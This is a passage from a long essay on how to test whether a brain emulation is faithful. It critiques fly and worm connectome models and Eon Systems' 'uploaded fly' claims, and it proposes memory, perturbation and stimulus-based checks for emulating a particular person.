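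The measurements differ from the wiring partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. Many of these are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that affect any cell with a matching receptor. In mutant worms with a defect in this release, the measurements agreed somewhat better with the wiring. In normal worms, some of these signals took effect in under a second between neurons with no direct connection.

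This counts against davidad's argument that, outside synapses, chemicals drift too slowly to matter for fast thinking. The argument may still hold for many signals in a human brain, where chemicals have farther to travel than in a worm's head. But mammals have the same machinery for releasing these chemicals, so someone planning a human scan would be rash to assume that it doesn't matter.

The experiment was limited to immobilised worms whose genetic changes had made them less active than normal ones. Responses also varied a lot between trials and animals, sometimes switching from excitation to inhibition. The atlas averages these responses, so a model that matched it perfectly might not match any individual worm.

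Still, it gives modellers something much harder to match than a zigzag path. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, is an early example of this kind of comparison. Its simulation stimulates a core set of movement neurons one at a time and maps the responses, so that the map can be compared with one measured in living worms.

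### What the fly model's 91% and 95% measure

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and wiring seems to predict more of what the fly's neurons do, at least in the circuits researchers have tested. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from the fly connectome. Every neuron follows the same simple rule. It fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and the voltage leaks back towards rest between inputs. The more synapses one neuron makes onto another, the stronger its effect. Whether that effect is to excite or inhibit depends on the neuron's transmitter, which was predicted by software. The modellers were free to choose only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the model.

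Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a folding mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest section. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 versions. This control is valuable because it shows that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring and not just on the network's size.

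The model also predicted two things nobody knew. Earlier work had suggested that one little-understood group of taste neurons helps attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding but didn't stop it when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on real flies confirmed both predictions.

Both accuracy figures later appeared in publicity for Eon Systems, where Shiu now works. One of the company's founders wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy" in a post that the forum user General_Effort shared as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, cited "91% behavior accuracy" for the company's simulated fly. The Verge's reporter, in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), couldn't work out what that figure meant, despite having studied animal behaviour.

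The 91% figure comes from the 2024 study, in which Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions in living flies. Most were yes-or-no predictions about single types of neuron, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it reduces feeding. The 95% figure doesn't appear in the study, but it matches one experiment, in which the researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for the proboscis to lift.

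| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis didn't lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. But most of these neuron types don't move the proboscis, so someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 87%. Of the 14 types that did move it, the model correctly predicted 10. The score also depends on how fast the modellers make the neurons fire. The table shows results for 50 spikes a second, and at 200 there were five more false alarms.

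Shiu and colleagues acknowledged this imbalance and reported that the 91% falls to 84% without this experiment. The model did less well on some of the harder questions. Earlier experiments had found five types of neuron that a fly needs to start feeding on sugar, and the model identified three of them by the study's own criterion.

The model did badly on neurons that work by inhibition, because its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them has no effect. It also did badly on a type of neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides, the same kind of signal that disrupted the predictions for the worm.

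This is a very good result for a model with one adjustable number. But neither percentage measures how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one, and both date from before the model had a body.

### The embodied fly of March 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Andregg wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful.

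The simulation repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons in the 2024 brain model. Activity spreads through the model, and the software reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain towards the body. The software translates their activity into commands such as "turn left" or "groom", and the simulated body carries them out. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next loop.

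| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| How taste and dust signals spread through the brain | The connectome, through the 2024 model |
| When to turn, walk, groom or feed | Activity in a few descending neurons, which the team linked to commands by hand |
| How the legs move | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| The flickering visual neurons | A separate model of the fly's visual system, with little effect on behaviour |
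| Hunger, hormones and learning | Largely missing |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, has about 15,000 neurons that turn general commands into leg movements. The simulation has no nerve cord, so the trained controllers do this instead.

Critics argued that this makes the video nearly worthless as evidence about the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on LessWrong, suggested replacing the connectome with a short script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward. The video would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) added that a body which already knows how to walk can turn even random signals into what looks like behaviour. The virtual world may also be so simple that the fly only ever has one sensible thing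 to do next, in which case its choices reveal very little.

Biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. The fly walked, even though the simulated brain was a worm's. Eon describes its own links between brain and body as chosen by hand, so the two systems aren't strictly comparable. But the result shows that lifelike walking isn't evidence of a fly's brain when the connection to the legs has been trained.

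Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said that without more detail nobody can tell whether Eon's fly is more accurate than a random network. The obvious test is to repeat the 2024 shuffling control with the body attached. If the fly still forages and grooms with scrambled wiring, the connectome isn't contributing much. Eon's account doesn't include such a test.

Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge asked, arguing that uploading comes in degrees. According to the LessWrong critique, that view makes the 2024 model a partial upload even before it had a body, along with every other model that uses anatomical wiring. In their 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, set a clearer minimum, requiring an emulation to cover nearly all the neurons, follow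 an accurate connectome, run at the timescale of spikes and represent the different types of cell. Eon's fly arguably fails the last requirement because its brain model gives every neuron the same electrical properties.

Some of the missing wiring is now available. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system, described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers could try to drive the legs through the fly's own circuits. A realistic walk would then be much better evidence that the emulation is faithful.

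A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons, and researchers can record from around 80% of its brain at once, so a model would have far more real activity to match. But the recordings are usually too slow to catch individual spikes. Mice are much closer to people, but the cubic millimetre mapped so far holds only about 120,000 of a mouse's 70 million neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

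### Does the copy remember what the animal learned?

None of these tests measures whether a copy resembles one particular animal, yet the whole point of copying a person is to reproduce that individual. The most direct test is to teach an animal something, scan it, and check whether the emulation reproduces what the animal learned. The organiser of the 2023 dialogue and his guests had in mind a version of this for the worm, using foraging habits learned before the scan.

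Suppose a lab trains 20 flies to expect sugar with one of two smells, tossing a coin for each fly to decide which smell. The lab checks that every fly has learned, then scans them all. The people who build the emulations don't know which smell each fly was trained on. The lab then presents both smells to each emulation and records which one it approaches. If the memories were lost, about half the emulations would still choose correctly by luck, and the chance of 15 or more doing so would be about 2%.

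The coin toss rules out most of the ways a demonstration can make a brain model look better than it is. Trained leg controllers can make any fly walk well, and gap-filling can supply what flies have in common, but neither contains information about how the coin landed for fly 12. If the emulation of fly 12 matches the coin toss more often than chance, the information must have come from that fly's brain.

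With enough scans of trained flies, a machine-learning system could learn to detect the trace of this particular lesson and set the emulation's preference to match, so the emulation could pass even if the rest of the model worked badly. The lab could prevent this by teaching the final group of flies a kind of lesson the builders had never seen, such as avoiding a colour, and telling the builders what it was only after they had finished.

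Nobody appears to have run this test on any animal. Carboncopies raised the same issue when it asked whether Eon's fly carried an individual's memories or synaptic strengths, and it concluded that a model without them is generic.

The 2024 brain model would probably fail the test. It calculates the strength of a connection from the number of synapses, with every synapse given equal strength, so it would miss any memory that the fly had stored by changing the strength of synapses without changing their number. A better scan might capture such a memory by measuring the size of each synapse or staining its receptors, and the test would show whether it does.

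Cost is the other obstacle, since testing twenty flies would require mapping twenty connectomes. Worms would be much cheaper, and researchers already have about ten wiring datasets for them. But given what Randi and colleagues found, a worm emulation would probably need to include neuropeptides and their receptors to be worth testing. I'd still regard a blind memory test on worms as better evidence for human emulation than any number of videos of a virtual fly.

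### From a typical fly to a particular person

Even if the fly model got all 164 predictions right, we would learn almost nothing about whether it preserved an individual, because Shiu and colleagues checked the predictions on other flies. They tested what happens when a certain type of neuron switches on, and the result is nearly the same in every healthy fly. A model built from a different fly should therefore get the same score. To detect the loss of individuality, a test must measure something that differs between individuals.

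The trained-animal test does that, but only for one memory. A preference between two smells is a single yes-or-no fact, and the lab chose a lesson it knew flies could learn well. A researcher's habits of judgement come from decades of experience and inherited temperament, and nobody knows how the brain stores most of them. A method could preserve strong, recent memories and still blur the weaker influences that make one person more careful than another.

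A commenter under the LessWrong critique noted that artificial networks keep working after engineers delete some of their connections or round off their numbers, and argued that brains, which evolved in noisy conditions, should be at least as robust. Neurons are also more interchangeable in a large brain than in a worm, where each has its own job, so errors in single cells should matter less as brains get larger.

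Another commenter replied that this holds only for independent errors, which tend to cancel out, and not for an error that affects every synapse in the same direction. LSD, for example, makes only a slight chemical difference at each synapse, but a tiny dose can transform how a person thinks. The first commenter answered that LSD also visibly affects small groups of neurons in a dish, so a comparison with living tissue would expose that kind of mistake early.

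That seems right for an error as large as LSD's, and it is a good reason to do the organoid tests, but it is less reassuring about smaller errors. If the model made one receptor slightly too weak throughout the brain, noise in an organoid recording might hide the difference, and flies would still remember smells. In a person, the same error might weaken the dread of being wrong that made a researcher recheck her results.

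Mice could narrow the gap a little. A lab could measure how cautious each of a hundred mice was, repeat the measurements to make sure the differences were stable, and then check whether the emulations showed the same differences. This would be the closest an animal experiment could come to testing whether emulation preserves character. However, it would require mapping a hundred whole mouse brains, and nobody has yet mapped one. Caution in a mouse is also a narrower trait than caution in a person, since it mostly means staying away from open spaces.

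## Comparing the emulation's inner workings with the brain's

Animal experiments can show that a copying method usually works, but not that it worked on a particular person. The team building an emulation also has to check it against that person's brain, and can compare their inner workings as part of the check. If one receptor is slightly too weak throughout the model, the emulation may still pass a vocabulary test. But some of its neurons will fire differently, and comparing their activity with recordings from the original brain might reveal the error.

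A mechanistic test compares activity inside the emulation with activity inside the original brain. The emulation's operators can easily read the voltage of every model neuron at every moment, but recordings from the original brain are very hard to get, and all of them have to be made before the scan.

### What the tests compare

Comparing the emulation with the brain spike by spike won't work for long, because chaos would soon make even a perfect copy fire at different times from the original. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest several measures, most of which describe the activity statistically. The table gives the main ones, with an example of a fault each could reveal.

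| Measure | What it describes | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | How many spikes a neuron or group fires per second | Connections that are too strong or too weak overall |
| Intervals between spikes | Whether a neuron fires steadily or in bursts | Wrong ion channels in a cell whose average rate is right |
| Correlations | Which neurons tend to be active together, and over what timescale | Missing or false connections |
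| Rhythms and synchrony | Whether groups of neurons fire in time with one another | Wrong delays between cells |
| Repeating patterns | Sequences of spikes that recur across many neurons | Lost traces of learning |
| Responses to stimuli | How activity changes when the person sees or hears something | Most large faults in the pathways involved |

Some faults come from how the computer runs the model rather than from the scan. If the model updates its neurons in time steps that are too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different moments can fire together, making the network artificially synchronised. A team can detect this without recordings from the original brain by rerunning the model with shorter steps and checking whether the synchrony decreases.

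Other mismatches are harder to interpret. Linssen and Koene point out that nobody yet has a general way to tell what spikes mean, so it is often unclear what a test on spikes measures. If two brain areas are 5% less correlated in the emulation than in the original, that might make no difference to her, or it might be the only visible sign of a serious error.

A good match on these measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a microprocessor can show some of the same patterns as a brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor switching on as a spike. As with neurons,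 most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but the group as a whole was strongly coordinated. Average activity in each region of the chip had its own rhythms, with a mix of frequencies much like a brain's.

The chip doesn't work like a brain, and its rhythms are just by-products of its calculations. If the processor in an old home computer can share these features with a brain, so can a badly flawed emulation. A large mismatch is therefore a sign that something is wrong, but a team needs more specific tests before it can treat a match as evidence that the emulation is faithful.

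### Explained variance and the noise ceiling

A more specific test is to predict how particular neurons respond to particular stimuli. The usual score is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the predictions ÷ variance of the responses)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response every time scores 0. Predictions can also score below 0, as those based on the worm's wiring diagram did.

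Even a perfect model can't score 1, because a neuron responds differently each time it gets the same stimulus. The noise ceiling is the highest score that this variation allows.

Suppose a neuron fires 2, 4, 6 and 8 spikes on average in response to four pictures, so the variance of the averages is 5. The response to any one picture also varies from showing to showing, with a variance of 5, which brings the total variance to 10. The best possible model predicts the four averages exactly but none of the variation between showings, so it explains 5 ÷ 10, or 50%, of the total variance. A model that explains 40% has therefore captured 80% of what any model could.

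The team can raise the ceiling by showing each picture several times and averaging the responses. With 20 showings, the variance of the remaining noise falls to 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, and the ceiling rises to 5 ÷ 5.25, or about 95%. But time with the original is limited, and the team could have used the 19 repeat showings to test 19 other pictures.

The word "noise" can be misleading, because it covers everything the experimenter didn't control. When a researcher looks at a picture of a dog, the variation in her response includes the effects of whatever else she was thinking about. A model could reach the noise ceiling for pictures without reproducing any of those thoughts. The team should also check that the emulation's responses vary as much as hers did, and in similar patterns.

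The score needs a baseline as well as a ceiling. If a generic emulation explains 70% of the explainable variance in her visual cortex and her own emulation explains 72%, the result is very little evidence that the emulation is a copy of her in particular. The fly model's 95% had the same weakness, since always answering "no" would have scored 87%.

### What could be recorded before the scan

Nobody has recorded nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the best worm recordings cover roughly half of the animal's neurons, and that a human has about 86 billion neurons.

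The methods that cover a whole human brain don't show single cells. Electrodes on the scalp (EEG) track activity to the millisecond but blend the signals of huge numbers of neurons. Functional MRI measures activity across the whole brain, but indirectly and slowly. Thin probes inserted into the tissue can detect individual spikes, but only from nearby cells. Even 10,000 neurons, an extraordinary number to record in a person, would be only about one in every 8.6 million of the original brain's neurons.

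Someone who has agreed to a fatal scan might accept more probes than a patient would. But the probes damage tissue, and the scan would copy the damage.

The team would also have to find the recorded cells again in the scan, which is possible in mice. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced and photographed the same tissue. A similar block of human cortex would allow a detailed comparison for one small area but reveal little about the rest of the brain.

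Whole-brain recordings are still useful. A team can use the activity of the emulated neurons to calculate what electrodes on the scalp would have picked up, then compare that with the original brain's EEG. This would catch large errors anywhere near the brain's surface, but it could miss an error that made some cells fire more and their neighbours fire less, because the two effects could cancel out in the calculated signal.

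Unrecorded neurons can also make different circuits look the same. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) gives an example with four neurons, two of them hidden. The first recorded neuron affects the second both directly and through the hidden ones. A hidden neuron's recovery after a spike can affect the recorded pair in much the same way as input from another hidden neuron. With enough data, slight differences might separate these two explanations, but with 86 billion neurons and 10,000 recordings, the number of possible explanations would be enormous.

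### Many circuits, one rhythm

Recording every neuron wouldn't completely solve the problem, because circuits with very different parts can produce the same activity. The classic demonstration comes from a small group of neurons that controls muscles in a lobster's stomach. Three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order, in a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simple model with one neuron of each type and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, ranging from zero to enough to almost completely control the receiving cell. They also made five or six versions of each neuron, with different mixtures of ion channels, and then simulated every combination.

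| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features of the rhythm within the range found in 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 15 features included how long each burst and the gaps between bursts lasted. Checking them ruled out nearly 98% of the circuits but still left almost half a million. Among those, six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

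Prinz and colleagues then made a much stricter comparison, looking for circuits that came within 10% of one medium-speed circuit's rhythm on all 15 features. They found 633, and most of the synapses in these circuits still varied over the full range. A more recent study of model circuits, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also required similar timing and found that 7 of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

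Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show that real circuits are built with such different parameters. Living neurons do seem to have some of this freedom. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, describe evidence that neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target, so different mixtures can produce the same result. But the objection matters less for emulation than for biology. Even if every lobster had identical synapses, a modeller who tuned a circuit to match the rhythm could still end up with any of the 452,516 models.

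This is a serious problem for a human emulation, because its builders would tune whatever the scan didn't determine until the activity looked right. If one set of parameters works, a great many others probably do too, and the original brain had only one of them.

A partial remedy is to look for many sets of parameters that fit the data instead of a single best one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a machine-learning method that estimates the whole range of parameters consistent with the data, and applies it to a 31-parameter model of a crab's version of the same circuit. Nobody could map that range for a whole human brain. But a team could build, say, ten versions of the emulation that fit the recordings equally well, and give them all the same research problems. If the versions disagree about which experiments to trust,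 the recordings aren't enough to determine what the team needs to know. If they agree, the remaining uncertainty may be harmless, though all ten could share a mistake.

### Why disturbing a circuit reveals more

Circuits that look alike under ordinary conditions can behave very differently when conditions change. Temperature is a natural test for crabs because their body temperature matches that of the surrounding sea. According to *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, the pyloric circuit keeps its normal pattern from about 7 to 27°C. Beyond some higher temperature, its rhythm breaks down.

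*How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* describes crabs caught after the winter of 2011–2012, when their part of the ocean was 6 to 8°C warmer than normal. Their rhythm was normal at low temperatures. When the researchers warmed the tissue, the rhythm continued until 36 or 37°C, far above the temperature at which circuits from earlier years had crashed. Months in warm water had changed the circuits in a way that no recording at low temperatures would have shown.

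Chemical changes can be used in a similar way. Various neuromodulators make the pyloric circuit produce different patterns of activity, and Prinz and colleagues suggested that requiring a model to respond correctly to these neuromodulators would narrow the set of acceptable circuits.

Perturbing a neuron and its copy can reveal differences that observing their activity would miss. Suppose a neuron's activity equals the excitation it receives minus the inhibition. In an invented example, the original receives excitation of 10 and inhibition of 6, while the copy receives 5 and 1. Both have an activity of 4, so observation alone can't distinguish them. A drug that halves inhibition raises the original's activity to 10 − 3 = 7, but the copy's only to 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

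The undisturbed recording gives one equation with two unknowns, which has infinitely many solutions. The drug gives a second equation, and only one pair of numbers satisfies both. A brain has trillions of unknowns, so no realistic number of disturbances would determine them all, but each well-chosen disturbance rules out copies that ordinary recordings can't.

In a perturbation test, researchers disturb the brain and its emulation in the same way and check whether they respond alike. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives an example in which injecting current into one neuron of a rhythmic circuit shifts the timing of the others, and these shifts show how strongly the neurons are connected.

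Models that fit ordinary recordings often fail such tests. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested whether networks fitted to recordings from the cortex could predict what happens when experimenters switch neurons on or off with light. The generic type of network that most researchers use predicted the effects poorly. Networks with some of the brain's own structure, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons that fire spikes, did better. This supports the case for copying the brain's mechanisms, and it also shows that a good fit to undisturbed activity is not enough.

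Controlling neurons with light requires genetic modification, so the team would need gentler methods for the person being emulated. A magnetic pulse through the skull can stimulate a patch of cortex while scalp electrodes record the response as it spreads. Doctors could also record her brain activity after a night without sleep or under a light dose of anaesthetic. The team would have to do all this before the scan and withhold some of the results from the emulation's builders.

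The team then has to apply the same disturbance to the emulation, which is difficult. To simulate a drug, they have to know which receptors it affects and by how much. If they get this wrong, even a perfect emulation will respond differently from the brain. Magnetic pulses are probably a better choice, because the team can calculate the currents they produce from physics and the shape of the head.

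### How much the wiring narrows the possibilities

Prinz and colleagues let the strengths of the synapses vary freely. A scan would narrow the possible strengths to some extent, since it shows which neurons connect and how large each synapse is.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the "teacher", stood in for a brain. The other, the "student", had the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a circuit that controls movement in larvae and the other from a circuit that tracks which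 way an adult is facing.

The student predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance when it had recordings from a few neurons and the wiring, but failed without the wiring. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many independent patterns the network's activity combines), not the number of neurons. A thousand neurons that only track compass direction have low-dimensional activity, because a couple of numbers describe the activity of all of them.

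This is encouraging for human emulation because a team might not need to record billions of neurons. The theory also indicates which neurons are the most useful to record, so surgeons could place their probes accordingly. But nobody knows the dimensionality of human brain activity, which is probably far higher than that of a fly's compass. The student also had a big advantage because it followed the same kind of equations as its teacher, whereas the builders of an emulation can't be sure that they have the right equations for neurons. Even a result "well above chance" may be far from good enough for an emulation.

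Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that previously reported advantages of networks with a connectome's layout mostly disappeared when the competing networks had equally fair starting values and each neuron had the same number of connections as in the connectome. This doesn't contradict Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result, because a brain-like layout is different from the exact wiring of the network you are trying to predict. But a team should still test its emulation against a version with scrambled wiring before crediting the scan for the emulation's performance.

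An emulation's accuracy may depend most on the properties that a scan shows least clearly. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that a model of the pyloric circuit tolerates changes to its synapses better than changes to the ion channels within its cells. Electron microscopes show synapses well but barely show ion channels. If human circuits are similar, wrong guesses about ion channels would harm an emulation more than errors in its synapses would.

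### New kinds of stimuli

A model trained on videos may predict responses to new videos by learning only what videos have in common, so predicting responses to a quite different kind of stimulus is a better test. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, applied this test to a model of the mouse visual cortex. They trained an artificial network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze the network's core, which held what the mice had in common, and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse.

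The fitted models predicted responses to kinds of image absent from their training, such as drifting stripes, flashing dots and patterns of noise. Wang and colleagues scored them by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach. For the stripes, 16 minutes of data from a new mouse watching video was enough for a typical score above 0.55, while models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour. A score of 0.55 is good for this field, but it means the model accounts for only about 30% of the explainable variance (the square of the score).

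The result also weakens any argument that a model shares the brain's mechanisms because it predicts the brain's responses well. Wang and colleagues' network is a simulation rather than an emulation, since it doesn't model the mouse's own neurons and synapses, and its core uses standard machine-learning components. If such a network can predict responses to new kinds of image, then an emulation's success at the same task doesn't show that it works like the brain. The mice were also only watching a screen, which is very different from weighing an argument.

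A model like this could still be a very useful stand-in for the original. The MICrONS team had only about 42 minutes of training data from each recording session and could record no more once the tissue was gone, but researchers can keep testing new images on a model of the mouse's responses indefinitely. A team could build such a model of the original's responses before the scan and use it for any tests they thought of later. Its answers would be less reliable than the original's. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* notes, for example, that the mouse model tends to place the spot on the screen that a neuron responds to closer to the centre than traditional measurements do, possibly because of how the model is built. If the emulation and the stand-in gave different answers, the team might not know which was wrong.

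### Searching for stimuli that expose a difference

Two models can agree on every ordinary picture and still disagree about unusual ones. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) generated pictures that pairs of artificial image-recognition networks classified differently, such as a squiggle that one network labelled a 3 and the other a 7. Then they showed people the pictures and asked what they saw. At most one network in a pair can match people's answer, so each picture is evidence against at least one of them.

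The search starts with a random image. A computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the disagreement between the models, changes the image slightly to increase the disagreement, and repeats. Neuroscientists use a similar technique on models of single neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening over a million images per neuron in a model, far more than anyone could try on a living animal, and generating new images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible.

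Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott (2023), in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances*, generated images and sounds that produced nearly the same activity inside an artificial network as a natural image or sound did. If the network worked like human perception, people should have recognised the generated version as the same thing. Often they couldn't recognise it at all, especially when the activity was matched at a late stage of the network's processing. Tests with ordinary pictures hadn't revealed this difference because the networks classify those pictures well.

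Ideally, researchers would search for stimuli to which the emulation and the original brain respond differently, but by the time the emulation exists, the original is no longer there to test.

If the team already has a generic human emulation, it can get around this by making several versions of it before the scan, each with a fault the team fears in the final copy, such as one type of receptor that is 10% too weak. It can then search for pictures, sounds or short puzzles to which the faulty and normal versions respond most differently, and record the original's responses to those before scanning her. When her emulation is ready, the team checks whether it responds as she did. An hour of these recordings should reveal more about the chosen faults than many hours of recording her responses to ordinary videos, though it might easily miss a fault that nobody had thought of.

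### Human or only "humanish"?

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg expected experiments to settle whether an emulation was human inside or only "humanish". He thought that if the project came close to succeeding, researchers could check whether the emulation's responses had the same kinds of causes as a living brain's. He also cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many features of a thing is to be that thing.

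Memory offers a good example of such an experiment. People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, have great trouble forming new lasting memories but keep most of their old ones. Operators could switch off the emulated hippocampus, see what the emulation remembers the next day, and then restore it from a saved state. If it went on forming new memories as usual, it would have to be storing them in some way that people don't. (A frozen emulation can't take this test, because it forms no lasting memories anyway.)

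But Sandberg worried that endlessly adjusting parameters would make bad models fit very well. He wanted the data to identify the right explanation as well as the right parameter values.

The optimism and the worry are compatible because they apply to different evidence. Dennett's principle is persuasive when a system shows many features that nobody deliberately built in. It is weak for features that the builders tuned the model to reproduce. It is weaker still where they used gap-filling, because a large enough network can imitate a long list of features without being simple. The lobster circuits show that even 15 features can be too few. A team could reasonably rely on the principle if its emulation correctly predicted dozens of varied perturbation results that the builders had never seen.

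Even then, most experiments on causes would compare the emulation with people in general. Doctors know what hippocampal damage usually does, but they won't have observed its effects in this particular researcher. Passing these tests would therefore be good evidence that the emulation works like a human brain, but weaker evidence that it works like hers.

Jonas and Kording disabled their chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. For 1,565 of the 3,510 transistors, all three did. So a copy of the chip could have a fault in any one of nearly half its transistors and still pass all three tests, even though other software might depend on that transistor. Similarly, recordings of someone watching videos would hardly test the circuits she uses to find a flaw in an argument. The original person should therefore spend much of her recording time doing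 the kind of work the emulation is meant to do.

The chip also gives some hope that an emulation might work before anyone understands it. The chip's simulation runs the games because the wiring is right and the rule for a transistor is simple and known. Nobody needed to work out how the chip functions from its activity, and Jonas and Kording couldn't when they tried with complete recordings and standard methods. But if nobody understood an emulation, its operators couldn't tell from its activity whether it still reasons well or still cares about being right. They would have to give it problems and see what it does.

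## Testing memory, ability and research skill

Operators can test an emulation's behaviour without a theory of what its neurons are doing. They give the emulation a task that the original also did before the scan, and compare the results. It makes sense to start with simple tasks that depend on a few stored facts, because failures on those are easier to trace to a cause, and then work up to research, which uses nearly everything the original knew.

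### Private memories

Linssen and Koene suggest checking whether the emulation can recall specific events from the person's life. The best events to test are those that appear in no document, photograph or recording the builders might have used. If the emulation remembers a talk that is on YouTube, the builders could have filled in that memory from the video instead of recovering it from the scan.

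Before the scan, the person being scanned could write a few hundred questions about her past, with her answers, and leave them with someone outside the project who would later mark the emulation's answers against hers. Her answers don't have to be true. If she wrongly remembers her grandfather's car as green, the emulation should too. She could also include questions about things that never happened, since an imitation might make up an answer where she would say she had no idea.

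Memories of her life can be easy to guess, so she should also learn some random ones. A computer could give her pairs of unrelated words, such as "candle" and "harbour". She would learn 50 pairs one year before the scan, 50 one month before, 50 one week before and 50 on the last day. When given "candle", the emulation has to answer "harbour". General knowledge about people would not help it guess the answer, so the pairs serve the same purpose as the coin toss in the proposed fly experiment.

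The pattern of failures would suggest where the fault is. If the emulation loses a similar share of every batch, the software that traced the scan may have missed connections throughout the brain. Linssen and Koene note that this seems to have happened in a map of a fruit fly larva's brain. They add that in a person it could look like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. If only the last day's pairs are missing, the scan may not capture the form in which the brain holds new memories.

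If the emulation types as fast as she did but can't recall the pairs, the team should check how it measured receptors. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad argued that the brain stores much of what people remember, as opposed to their skills, in the relative numbers of receptors at different synapses.

Remembering too much is also a mismatch. If she had forgotten 80 of the 200 pairs by the day of the scan and the emulation gets 30 of those right, the model may be making weak memories too easy to retrieve.

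### Working memory and reasoning

Working memory holds information in mind for a few seconds while a person uses it. In one standard test, the N-back, people watch a series of letters and respond when the current one matches the letter N steps earlier. In another, they see an abstract figure and, after a delay, pick it out from similar ones. Varying the delay helps locate a fault. If the emulation does badly even with no delay, it may not be seeing the figure properly. If it matches the original after two seconds but not after thirty, it probably can't sustain the neural activity that holds the figure in memory.

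A small drop might also come from the wrong level of a single chemical. Linssen and Koene cite a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. People with one common variant of the gene tend to have slightly better working memory. A modeller who set dopamine a little too low could therefore produce an emulation slightly worse at the N-back and perhaps less motivated.

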